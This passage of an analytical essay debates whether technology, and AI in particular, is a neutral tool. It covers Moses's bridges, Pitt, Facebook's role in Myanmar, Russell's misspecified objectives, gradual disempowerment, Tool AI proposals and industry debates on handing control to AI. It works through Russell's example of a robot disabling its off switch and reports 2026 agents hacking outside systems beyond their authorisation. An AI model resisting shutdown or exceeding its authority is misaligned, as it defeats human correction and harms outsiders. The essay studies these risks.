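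Critics of the story also point out that buses could not legally use the parkways. According to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, the planning historian Thomas Campanella found that all the early American parkways excluded commercial traffic, including buses, to keep the roads attractive. But he also compared the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period, and Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that Moses's were substantially lower. Their clearance averaged 107.6 inches, or about nine feet, on the eastbound side.

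The bridges were unusually low, but the evidence for Moses's reason for building them that way is mostly what his associates remembered. The ban on buses doesn't quite rule out the reason Caro gave, since a legislature can lift a ban with one vote, but changing a bridge means rebuilding it. Winner's general argument doesn't depend on the Moses example, because the tomato harvester changed who held power in an industry even though nobody seems to have intended it.

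### Dependence and mediation

Ivan Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) is about how tools affect their users. Illich called a tool "convivial" if it lets people act on their own initiative and creativity. He counted schools and hospitals as tools, and thought that these institutions and many machines tend to pass two thresholds. They do a great deal of good after the first, but after the second, professionals use them to manage people, who come to depend on them. He thought medicine passed its first threshold around 1913, when a patient who saw a doctor began to have a better than even chance of effective treatment. He dated the second to the middle of the century, when, in his view, the medical system had become a cause of illness.

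Illich also described a "radical monopoly", as when a city built around the car excludes people who don't drive, however many brands of car they could buy. Similarly, a parent may have to join a social network because the school's sports club announces its matches nowhere else. The network serves her own purpose, but she couldn't easily have refused to join. Illich's thresholds are hard to locate, though, and one device can fall on both sides of them, as when a phone lets a deaf person call a taxi but keeps her brother up until three in the morning.

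The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that technology comes between people and the world and shapes both. In a passage quoted in Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, he writes that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman and the other person a potential victim. When someone is shot, he says, neither the gun nor the shooter acted alone. He adds that this doesn't reduce human responsibility.

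Miller is sympathetic but points out that Verbeek's evidence is how it feels to use a thing, and that people's feelings differ. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt powerful and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger.

The philosopher David Morrow makes an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. According to a post published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, he holds that technologies are not always neutral because they make some options easier or harder. A gun makes killing easier for Miller and Canada alike. A video feed that starts the next clip automatically makes it effortless to keep watching, while stopping still takes a decision. The viewer's wishes may not have changed in the past hour, but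 she is now more likely to act on some of them than on others.

### Pitt's defence of neutrality

Joseph Pitt gave the fullest defence of neutrality in a 2014 article with a title taken from the slogan about guns. He defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act. Miller reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. If artefacts contain values in any interesting sense, people must be able to find those values in them by observation.
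2. People cannot do so.
3. So artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

To support the second premise, Pitt imagines the plans for one of Moses's overpasses. They give the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed as numbers, and nothing on the paper marks one as prejudice and the other as engineering. People also see different things in the same object. A football stadium may mean prestige to a university's president and a step towards a professional career to a player, so Pitt asks whose values it contains. As for the trivial sense, an engineer does weigh cost against safety when she chooses how to cast a ceiling, but people weigh values in all their decisions, so this isn't special to technology.

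Miller answers with the example of a city bench that has high bars between the seats. Nobody needs the bars to sit, but they stop homeless people from sleeping there. He says that if a feature is necessary for a purpose of this kind and has no other reasonable justification, the artefact embodies the value behind it. He adds that such values are not trivial, because they can outlast the people who chose them. New York could have made its subway accessible to disabled passengers at the start, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it and moving the pipes and cables around it.

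Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, thinks it is a mistake to describe artefacts as merely physical objects. A list of a bridge's stones and measurements leaves out that it is a bridge. To say what an artefact is, one has to mention its function, which researchers can discover by observation, as biologists did with the heart and as historians do when they look for a designer's intentions. Some functions are unintended. In 2009 a widely watched video showed an HP camera following a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels argues that technologies that add to social inequality go against fairness even if their makers meant no harm.

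Pitt could accept nearly all these facts. He could agree that a sea dike protects people and that people value safety, and still insist that the valuing happens in the people. On these facts, the disagreement is largely about where values are located. But Pitt also claims that machines don't make anyone do anything, and Miller has the stronger argument on that point, since a wall around a housing estate makes the neighbours walk round it.

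Pitt also worries that people who find values in machines will blame the machines for their own actions. Miller replies that people can avoid blame at least as easily by calling technology neutral. Arms companies say they only supply neutral tools, and Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, claimed at Nuremberg that he had dealt only with technical matters.

### When the artefact's function is to select

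Pitt asked his opponents to point to the place on the plans where the value is. With a ranking system they can come close, because a formula for expected viewing time specifies which videos should go above others. Miller proposes that a value is anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs as more desirable than others. The formula expresses a value almost literally by that definition, but not by Pitt's, because the employees who chose the formula, not the software, do the endorsing.

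Pitt's thesis therefore survives, but it no longer supports the conclusion people usually want from it, that the good or harm a tool does depends on its user. A hammer lies in a drawer until somebody has a use for it, but a feed limits which videos a viewer can choose from before she makes any choice. She can then only watch or skip the ones it shows her.

The company could not make the feed neutral by removing the formula either. Suppose a user follows one account that posts twenty times a day and another that posts once. If the feed shows the newest posts first, she will see about twenty posts from the first account for every one from the second. If it shows one post a day from each account, she will see both equally often. Each rule favours somebody, and someone at the company has to pick one. If Pitt is right that only people have values, the values that order this user's feed mostly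 belong to people she has never met.

### Whose values?

According to Feenberg's critical theory, people can choose which values to build into a technology, so they can also argue about whose values a design should serve and change the design. He thinks the problem is that societies have lacked good institutions for doing this, and he wants a more democratic design process.

Winner's article gives the example of ordinary buses, buildings and sidewalks, which many disabled people could not use because designers had long neglected them. During the 1970s disabled Americans organised and made this a public issue. Engineers began to redesign many things, without anyone having to prove that the original designers were malicious.

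Software can be surprisingly durable, although it should be easier to redirect than concrete because a company can change it without digging up a street. Miller notes that in 2016 the United States still controlled its nuclear arsenal with 1970s computers that used 8-inch floppy disks. Organisations keep such systems partly because nobody remembers everything the old code does. Campaigning for a different feed is also harder in one way than the campaign by disabled Americans was, because viewers can't see the posts that a ranking system left out, while a wheelchair user can see a step.

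Even when a system is easy to change, someone must have the authority to change it. Linda du Plessis of North-West University in South Africa argues, in The Citizen's *Don't ask whether AI will take your job*, that a small group of people controls the most widely used AI software. She thinks the public should question their motives and ask whose interests they serve. Du Plessis agrees with the instrumentalists that AI is not autonomous, and this is why she is worried. If a company's owners had perfect control of a feed or a chatbot, it would be under human control, but hardly any of its users could direct it.

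This political argument is hard to reconcile with Ellul's and Engels's. If a technical system determines how whoever runs it must act, new owners would soon behave like the old ones, and breaking up a company would achieve little. If owners choose freely, it matters a great deal who they are and what the law lets them do. The feed suggests that owners are partly constrained and partly free. Any owner of a large platform needs an automatic ranking rule and can fairly plead necessity for having one, but not for the particular rule chosen, since different owners could choose different rules and a legislature could forbid some of them.

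### Gunkel's challenge

The philosopher David Gunkel questions whether the instrumental theory is still useful, even if it is true. He grants that it may be right about what learning algorithms and social robots are. But people talk with these machines, and in Turing's test a machine counts as intelligent if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. Gunkel thinks someone who insists on treating such a machine as a mere instrument is out of touch with how people live with it.

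Bryson would answer that people should correct their reactions and keep the theory. She has a point, because a lonely man's affection for a chatbot is no evidence that it feels any for him, and its manufacturer may have designed it to win his affection. But Gunkel's observation still matters for control. Someone using a hammer notices when it misses the nail, but someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may not check its advice at all, even if he would readily agree that it is only a tool.

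## The view that AI is an agent to which control is passing

Gunkel grants that AI may be an instrument, but Yuval Noah Harari, whose claim Margaryan disputes, does not. In *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, Harari writes that earlier inventions always gave people more power because people decided how to use them. A bomb does not decide whom to kill, and a gramophone cannot compose a symphony. He argues that AI "isn't a tool – it's an agent" because it can make decisions and create new ideas by itself. Computers already decide whether some people get a mortgage or a job. Harari expects power to pass from humans to algorithms as people hand over more of these decisions.

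Harari worries about "AI bureaucrats" gaining influence inside institutions, and he isn't predicting a robot uprising. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the editor Nathan Gardels, he said that films such as *The Terminator* mislead people. He compared AI to a corporate tax lawyer, who would be helpless on the savannah but is very powerful inside the American legal system. Similarly, a chatbot cannot build an army, but it could have great influence inside a bank or a media company.

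Van Biezen (2025) argues in *AI is not a Tool* that people now delegate so many decisions to machines that they can no longer assume AI is a "dumb tool". An instrumentalist would reply that a bank that lets software approve loans has made a decision of its own. The bank chose the software's criteria, and it can go back to using loan officers. People also let a thermostat decide when to turn on the heating. Delegation threatens people's control only if they can no longer tell what the machine is deciding or take the decision back.

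Harari's claim about who makes the decisions matters more here than whether he calls AI a "tool". In another passage, quoted in a Taipei Times review of *Nexus*, he calls AI "the first tool" that can make decisions by itself. He supports this claim mainly with a case from Myanmar.

### Facebook in Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's security forces began a campaign of violence against them, and the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) found enough evidence to justify investigating senior officers for genocide. For several years before the campaign, officers, monks and ordinary users had posted on Facebook that Muslims were invaders or dogs.

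Harari rejects the instrumental view of Facebook's feed. The company, now called Meta, held that view for years, maintaining that it was a neutral platform that malicious people had misused, according to Fortune (2022). In a passage of *Nexus* that The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar* reprints, Harari writes that in 2016–17 the company's algorithms made "active and fateful decisions by themselves" and resembled newspaper editors more than printing presses. They recommended posts by Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk, to hundreds of thousands of people. Harari says they could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes instead. He told Gardels that companies had set such algorithms to increase engagement (users' recorded reactions, such as clicks, comments and viewing time) and that nobody had instructed them to spread hatred.

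The best evidence for this account comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021. Amnesty International (2022) analysed them and concluded that Facebook's ranking and recommendation systems actively spread content that incited violence, because inflammatory content was more likely to attract engagement. In one document from August 2019, an employee wrote that "optimizing for engagement" was a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform.

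Amnesty also gives an example from Myanmar itself. After a riot in 2014, Facebook released stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could put on hateful posts. According to an activist who had promoted the stickers, the algorithms counted each one as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so made the post more visible.

This evidence has limits. The internal documents that Amnesty quotes in its summary concern Facebook as a whole, and the sticker story relies on activists' observations. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in that country. Ranking probably made hateful posts more prominent there, but it is hard to tell by how much.

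Harari also told Gardels that the algorithms had done something "unexpected and unanticipated", but by 2017 this was no longer true. Amnesty International recounts that the researcher Matt Schissler warned in 2014 that social media could strengthen the justifications for mass violence in Myanmar. That July, a false rumour on Facebook set off four days of rioting in Mandalay, in which two people died. The authorities blocked the site there, reportedly after failing to reach the company. Activists travelled to Facebook's headquarters in California and told staff that it risked contributing to a genocide. In 2016, Facebook's own researchers wrote that its recommendation systems "grow the problem" of extremism.

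Facebook's managers did little in response. In mid-2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin. Facebook later said it had added dozens, but one investigation found only five in April 2018, when Myanmar had 18 million users. The UN investigators reported one post four times. It attacked a human rights defender for working with them, and users had called for his death in the comments. Each time, Facebook replied that the post broke no rule. These were failures by people, and the ranking system's independence does not explain them.

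Myanmar's military used Facebook as a tool. Its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, posted on 1 September 2017 that "our country has no Rohingya race". The Ethics Centre writes that Myanmar sent military officials to Russia to learn online propaganda techniques, and TRANSCEND relays a newspaper report that the military spread hate propaganda and false news on Facebook for years. The troops who attacked the Rohingya were also under human control. The UN mission concluded from how well their operations were coordinated that a single command directed them.

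Individual users made choices too. Wirathu shared the rumour that led to the Mandalay riot, and he had always reached people through books and sermons as well. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* describes calls for violence in speeches, temples, YouTube videos and anonymous Bluetooth messages. In 2012 a crowd pulled ten Muslims off a bus and beat them to death. So few people in Myanmar were online then that the International Crisis Group doubted the internet had been decisive.

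How much of the later violence Facebook caused is still uncertain. In March 2018, the UN mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, said that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission was more cautious in its September report, calling Facebook a "useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate and asking for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence.

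Amnesty used a test from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under this test, a company causes a harm if its actions alone produce it, and contributes to the harm if it substantially helps or encourages someone else to cause it. Investigators consider how much the company raised the risk, whether it should have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. Amnesty concluded that Facebook had contributed. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, and it still leaves the generals and soldiers responsible for the killing.

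Harari is right that nobody at Facebook chose to put a particular post by Wirathu at the top of a particular user's feed, which Facebook's defence leaves out. But it is misleading to say that the algorithms could have chosen sermons. A newspaper editor can refuse to print a story that would sell well because she thinks it will get somebody killed, whereas a system that ranks only by engagement doesn't account for that risk. Facebook's algorithms would have favoured sermons only if users had reacted to them more, or if employees had changed the objective. Advertising revenue gave the company a reason not to change it, and the Taipei Times reviewer thought it odd that *Nexus* hardly mentions capitalism.

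An instrumentalist could therefore say that the feed was a badly designed tool, which some people misused and others failed to repair. Harari could accept almost all of that, and the remaining dispute over whether the system "decided" anything is mostly about words. Hate propaganda can also be deadly without an algorithm. Amnesty cites a study of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which found that killings were 65–77 per cent higher in villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting such propaganda. People chose what that station broadcast, but a ranking algorithm lets a company spread propaganda that none of its employees wants to spread. This fact counts against the view that a tool's effects always match somebody's intentions.

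### Pursuing the wrong objective well

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell describes the standard way of building AI, in which engineers specify an objective and then build a machine that is good at achieving it. His example of the danger in this approach is King Midas, whose wish left out nearly everything else he cared about, including being able to eat, which he had probably never needed to mention to his servants. Russell's argument does not depend on whether machines make decisions in Harari's sense.

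Suppose a clinic uses scheduling software whose objective is to maximise the number of patients a doctor sees in an hour. A visit helps a patient only if it lasts at least ten minutes, but the objective leaves this out. If the software can only trim visits from fifteen minutes to twelve, the doctor sees five patients an hour instead of four, and the visits are still long enough to help. Better software that can redesign the whole timetable may schedule sixty one-minute visits, which help nobody. The objective was equally wrong in both cases, but it did no harm until the software became good enough at pursuing it.

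Russell has also put the point more generally. If people care about *n* features of the world and the objective includes only *k* of them, a system that searches hard for the highest score will often push the other *n − k* features to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower the score and may raise it a little. In the clinic, the length of a visit was one of the omitted features.

In this argument, a system is "goal-directed" if it chooses actions by how well they are likely to serve its objective, and chooses different ones when circumstances change. A chess program is goal-directed because it searches for another attack when its opponent blocks the first. A rock rolling downhill is not, because it has no way to select a different route when a wall blocks its path.

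This definition doesn't mention consciousness. Russell asks readers to imagine a program whose code leads them to predict that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity. Learning that the program would also be conscious would give them no reason to change that prediction. Margaryan may be right that machines cannot reflect on themselves, but that would not improve the clinic's timetable.

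The same reasoning applies to switching a machine off. Russell's example is a robot that someone has told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it any wish to survive. If *G* is the score for achieving the goal, *p* is the probability that someone will switch the robot off first, and *c* is the cost of disabling the switch, then:

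expected score if it leaves the switch alone = (1 − *p*) × *G*

expected score if it disables the switch = *G* − *c*

Disabling the switch gives the robot a higher expected score whenever *c* is less than *p* × *G*. If the coffee is worth 100 points (*G*), the chance of a shutdown is 10 per cent (*p*) and disabling the switch loses the robot 5 points (*c*), its expected score is 90 if it leaves the switch alone and 95 if it disables it.

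A forum post titled *AGI isn't just a technology* reserves the term "full agency" for systems that choose their own subgoals, such as stopping human interference. It places a saw, a chess program, a language model and a human on a spectrum, which is more useful than Harari's division between tools and agents because it directs attention to what a system can do.

A system can make the robot's calculation only if it can take its own shutdown into account and has some action available that would prevent it. Nothing in the reports on Myanmar suggests that Facebook's ranking system met either condition. Its objective served people badly, as in the story of Midas, but the objective stayed in place because managers left it there, not because the system resisted correction.

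Russell's argument also assumes that a system pursues a fixed objective, which may not be true of a language model. Developers train it to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly, but this may produce a large set of habits rather than a single goal. A commenter replying to the forum post wrote that language models "react to stimuli, then go silent again", and that AI was so far "just a technology". When the comment was written, early attempts to turn language models into agents, such as AutoGPT, had recently failed. Developers have since built agents that work on a task for hours, largely because agents are more useful to customers, so the comment no longer describes every system. But the ability to work on a task for hours doesn't show that these agents have goals that last beyond it.

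An instrumentalist can reply that a machine is a perfect tool if it does exactly what its owner asked, and that Midas should have asked for something else. Russell would agree that the mistake was Midas's. The two sides disagree about whether people can find and correct such mistakes in time as machines get better at pursuing objectives. Wiener and Samuel disagreed about the same question. Someone who compares AI to trains expects ordinary testing to be enough. Russell thinks people will almost never write down everything they care about, so he thinks engineers should stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective.

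### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026 several AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their agents had done things they were not authorised to do. In some cases, agents broke into the computers of outside organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The laboratories stopped the agents and paused some of their own work.

In these incidents, developers could still correct their systems, but they sometimes did so only after outsiders had suffered harm. An instrumentalist can fairly call the incidents malfunctions, and some happened partly because people had set up the tests badly. But unlike a faulty train, an agent may search for gaps in a barrier, which makes the barrier harder to test.

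An agent can exceed its authority while working on the task its developers gave it, simply because the forbidden route is the quickest, so these incidents don't prove that the agents wanted to be free. They are also weak evidence about feeds and chatbots, because a ranking system can only select and order posts, and a chatbot that can only write replies cannot break into a computer. Such systems do harm mainly through what people see or read, and, as with Wiener's bottle factory, an off switch doesn't help until somebody notices the harm.

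### Losing control without a rebellion

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI system rebelled. In their view, institutions serve people partly because voters and customers make them, and partly because they cannot function without people. If AI replaced people as workers, officials and soldiers, institutions would no longer need them. People could still vote and complain, but with much less leverage.

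Firms need people to do the work and to buy the products. If machines do nearly all the work more cheaply, wages fall and people have less to spend. If households buy 70 per cent of what an economy produces, and firms and governments buy the rest, a company that ignores households gives up most of its market. If the households' share falls to 10 per cent, the company can ignore them and lose very little. Competition also discourages companies from keeping humans in charge, because a company whose directors review every decision will be slower than one that leaves the decisions to software.

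One objection is that people would still own the machines and spend the profits. This is true, but many people own few shares or none, so the economy might respond only to a small group of owners. Even the owners might have less control than they think if they rely on AI to manage investments they no longer understand.

Culture has always depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. This limits how harmful an idea can be, since one that ruins everyone who adopts it eventually runs out of followers. AI systems can now write stories and arguments, recommend them, and summarise them for other AI systems, and some people spend hours talking to AI companions. Ideas might then spread because they suit the software that selects them, regardless of their effect on people. Myanmar may have been a partial early example, since people wrote the hateful posts but software helped determine which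 ones others saw.

States need taxes, soldiers and officials, so citizens have power beyond their votes. They can strike, refuse to pay taxes, or refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies, and uses AI for its policing and paperwork, depends much less on citizens' cooperation. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about oil states, whose rulers have less reason to bargain with taxpayers. Elections might continue, but a government that lost one would find it easier to ignore the result.

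Myanmar complicates this part of the argument because its military depended on human soldiers, and they still carried out the attacks on the Rohingya. A state's need for people therefore does not protect everyone. But the Rohingya had in effect lost their citizenship, and the state needed very little from them. Their treatment is at least consistent with the idea that governments neglect people whose cooperation they don't need.

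When people lose power in one of these areas, they can often use another to get it back. Badly paid workers have voted for labour laws, and newspapers have exposed corrupt ministers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that all three could weaken together. Rich companies lobby governments, governments regulate the media, and the media influence what voters want. Each step might seem sensible to the person taking it, as when a hospital replaces an overworked clerk with AI. Harari adds that nobody could then switch AI off without shutting down hospitals, schools and armies all over the world. Myanmar's authorities could block Facebook in Mandalay because the city could manage without it for a while.

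The argument is a forecast that depends on AI becoming a cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. If people remain necessary for even a fairly small part of important work, they keep some bargaining power. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt AI slowly, governments will also have time to respond, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. But they would have to act while they still depended on their citizens, when the danger would be least obvious.

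An instrumentalist can say that every machine in this story is still a tool, and that people with bad incentives are using it. Kulveit and colleagues could agree, because their argument doesn't require any machine to be an agent. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, most people could lose their influence. They disagree with Mueller about whether people would act together to prevent this. Mueller relies on public policy when markets and companies go wrong, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments would stop responding to people for much the same reason that companies would.

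## The view that AI can stay a tool only if it is limited

Some people share Russell's worry about machines that pursue objectives too well, but think the answer is to avoid building them. On this view, an AI system is a tool only if its makers design it to be one, and somebody then has to stop the makers, their customers and their competitors from turning it into something else. Margaryan and Bryson also say people should keep AI under control, but this position adds specific limits on what companies may build.

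### Showing options without acting on them

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an early version of this view in 2012. In a review of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that studied the dangers of superhuman AI, he complained that its researchers had neglected a safer kind of system, which he called Tool AI. Tool AI informs or assists people and does not act on its own.

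His example was Google Maps, which is much better than people at planning routes. The program scores many possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like it can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program has no reason to trick her, because getting her to take the route isn't one of its goals.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs that share a first step:

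1. Both work out which action would do most to increase some quantity, given the available data.
2. The agent carries out that action. The tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives.

He thought programmers could almost always separate the two steps, so people could benefit from a machine's intelligence without giving it any power to act. This would also partly answer Wiener's fear that machines would act before anyone could correct them, because a tool does nothing until the user agrees.

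Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, replied the following month. He thought Google Maps was a misleading example, because everybody already knows what makes a route good. Suppose a health minister asks for a plan to eliminate malaria, and the system produces ten thousand steps, one of which releases a new organism. She cannot check the plan, so she relies on a summary. The plan may have millions of effects and the summary has room for perhaps fifty, so the system has to pick out the ones she would care about. To do that well, it needs a good model of what people value. But agents were dangerous in the first place because it is hard to give a machine such a model. Yudkowsky concluded that making a general Tool AI safe would take much the same expertise as making an agent safe.

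His objection is strongest where users cannot check the answer, and ministers usually cannot. A mathematician who asks for a proof, by contrast, doesn't have to trust the system that wrote it, because she can have a separate program verify every line.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The "want" in the title is a figure of speech. He argued that even if Tool AI were perfectly safe, people would have strong reasons to turn it into something else:

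1. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice, approve it and carry it out.
2. This costs time and money, so a system that acts by itself is worth more to most buyers.
3. Learning also involves actions, such as choosing which examples to study, how long to think about a problem, and when to look something up.
4. A system that learns to take these actions well will learn more from the same amount of data and computing power.
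5. So agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as quicker to act, and anyone who uses only tools will fall behind.

Google's data centres illustrate the economic half of the argument. In 2016 its subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so by 2018 the company had turned the tool into an agent by letting it change the settings directly. The company limited what the system could do, and the operators could take back control at any time.

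The part about learning is less obvious. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the smallest effective dose of a drug among 1,024 possible doses. A learner that chooses its own experiments can test the middle dose, discard half the possibilities, and repeat. It needs 10 tests, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A learner that receives results for doses in random order must wait for both the smallest dose that works and the one just below it, which takes about 680 tests on average. Even if both learners are equally good at drawing conclusions from a result, the first needs fewer tests because it chooses which doses to test.

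By 2026 the economic prediction had largely come true, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code and several companies were selling agents. The prediction about learning also has some support. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes how the model Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits by proposing a design, getting feedback from an automated evaluator and trying again, with no human input between rounds. According to Anthropic, some of the circuits were at least ten times more efficient than published ones.

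But much of the intelligence in these agents came from passive learning, in which a model does not choose what to read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern methods mostly harness what a model has learned by predicting a very large body of text. The model then gains a great deal from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering, and developers now train this skill partly by rewarding success. So Gwern was right that a system improves when it can decide how to work on a problem, though he underestimated how capable prediction alone could make a system.

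This partly supports Karnofsky's view. The two steps can be separated, since a company can offer a model as a chatbot that only answers questions or connect the same model to a browser and a bank account. But the separation is easy to undo. A customer with modest programming skills can write a short program that carries out the advice of an advice-only model and feeds the results back to it.

### What to leave out

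Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants to prevent AI systems from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he has since revised, Aguirre (2023) takes the letters of AGI (usually "artificial general intelligence") to stand for these three abilities. He argues that people are so effective because they have all three, and that a system combining them at the level of the most capable humans could replace people wholesale, while a more powerful one could replace companies or nations.

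He would let companies build systems that lack at least one of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A program that predicts protein shapes is extremely good at one task and does nothing until a scientist uses it. A chatbot can discuss almost anything, but if it cannot act, its user has to decide what to do with the answer. On this account, people could have cures and safer roads without building a general replacement for themselves.

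To keep companies away from the full combination, Aguirre would limit the computing power they use, both in total when they train a model and per second when they run it. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine all three properties, which means that a victim would not have to prove negligence. Researchers estimate the computation needed for training with a simple formula:

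arithmetic operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens of training text

Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An inspector can estimate this number without understanding how the model works. A company would also find it hard to hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

Such a limit is weak because it measures none of the three properties. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years a company could stay under the cap and build a model that would have needed eight times as much computation at the start. A company could also use ordinary software to make a legally trained model more autonomous. The cap would have to fall over time, and it would probably delay the problem more than solve it.

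Yoshua Bengio, who helped to develop deep learning, would build AI without any goals. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no preference about what happens. One part would generate theories that fit the evidence, and another would answer questions by weighing all of those theories. The system would also distinguish what somebody has written from what is true, which a model trained to imitate text can easily confuse.

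Bengio suggests using such a system to check what an agent is about to do. It would estimate the risk like this:

probability of harm = sum, over all theories, of (probability that the theory is true × probability of harm if it is)

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and an action's chance of doing harm is 1 per cent if the first is true, 5 per cent if the second is true and 50 per cent if the third is true. The overall risk is 0.6 + 1.5 + 5 = 7.1 per cent, so a system that blocks anything above 2 per cent would block the action. If the system used only the most probable theory, it would estimate the risk at 1 per cent and allow the action. Most of the danger comes from a theory that is probably false, which is why Bengio wants the system to keep track of its uncertainty.

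Researchers have yet to show that a system of this kind can match the best ordinary models. Bengio's design might prevent goals from arising by accident in training, but a person could still supply one by asking the system which action would be most likely to achieve it, carrying out the answer, reporting back and asking again. The whole arrangement would be an agent, even though the system itself has no goals.

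Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, uses the phrase "humanist superintelligence". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that Microsoft set up a team under him in November 2025 to build advanced AI that would "work for, in service of, people and humanity." Suleyman said he preferred systems aimed at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, to an unbounded system with great autonomy. In Aguirre's terms, he would keep the intelligence and restrict the generality and autonomy. However, Microsoft was also expanding its investment in chips and hiring more researchers, and Suleyman names no measurement by which an outsider could tell when the company had gone too far. So far this is a statement of intent, and Microsoft itself would judge whether it had kept to it.

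### Will competition break the limits?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has long objected to forecasts in which AI gets much more capable but remains a "mere tool". He thinks the forecasters assume what they need to show. He argues that if AI makes better decisions than people, those who let it decide will outcompete those who insist on checking, who will then have to stop checking or be displaced.

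Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes the same pressure in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay published by OpenAI that gives only his own views. He imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people could even with AI's help. Its owners would have a strong incentive to hand over control to those systems, and if every firm did the same, people would lose their leading role in the economy, as *Gradual Disempowerment* also warns. Ball says that much of the AI industry silently accepts such a future as inevitable, though not necessarily as good. He urged his audience to reject it when he gave the lecture behind the essay at Harvard in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

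Some limits survive competition. An airline could save money by flying with one pilot, but regulators require two on large passenger jets, and its rivals have to obey the same rule. The argument from competition works much better against voluntary restraint than against an enforced law. But a national rule for AI would have more gaps than one for aviation, because a country can inspect the planes that land at its airports, while an AI company abroad can serve customers over the internet.

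### The Axios report and Amodei's answer

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began to argue about these questions in public. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that early in the month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". He said curing cancer was "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to lose all agency, control and voice in exchange. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", though neither he nor Altman named Anthropic.

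On 25 November the news site Axios named it. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, cited unnamed sources who described a common view inside the company that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees thought humans would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Supporters argue that if statistics show self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, people who insist on driving are choosing more deaths. They extend this argument to medicine and disaster prevention, and conclude that at some point refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical.

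An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued publicly for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills cited some of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he had said that society would want to leave decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deployed them first. In 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and order humans around. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

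These remarks show that Amodei expects AI to take over a great deal of work and welcomes some of this, but not that he wants people to give up free will. That phrase is much stronger than the "some decision-making power" in the report itself. The remark hardest to reconcile with his present position comes from his 2024 essay. *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in humans. He offered this as only one possible future economy and said that the AI's judgement could derive from human values, but AI would still be deciding who gets what, which is a large part of what governments do.

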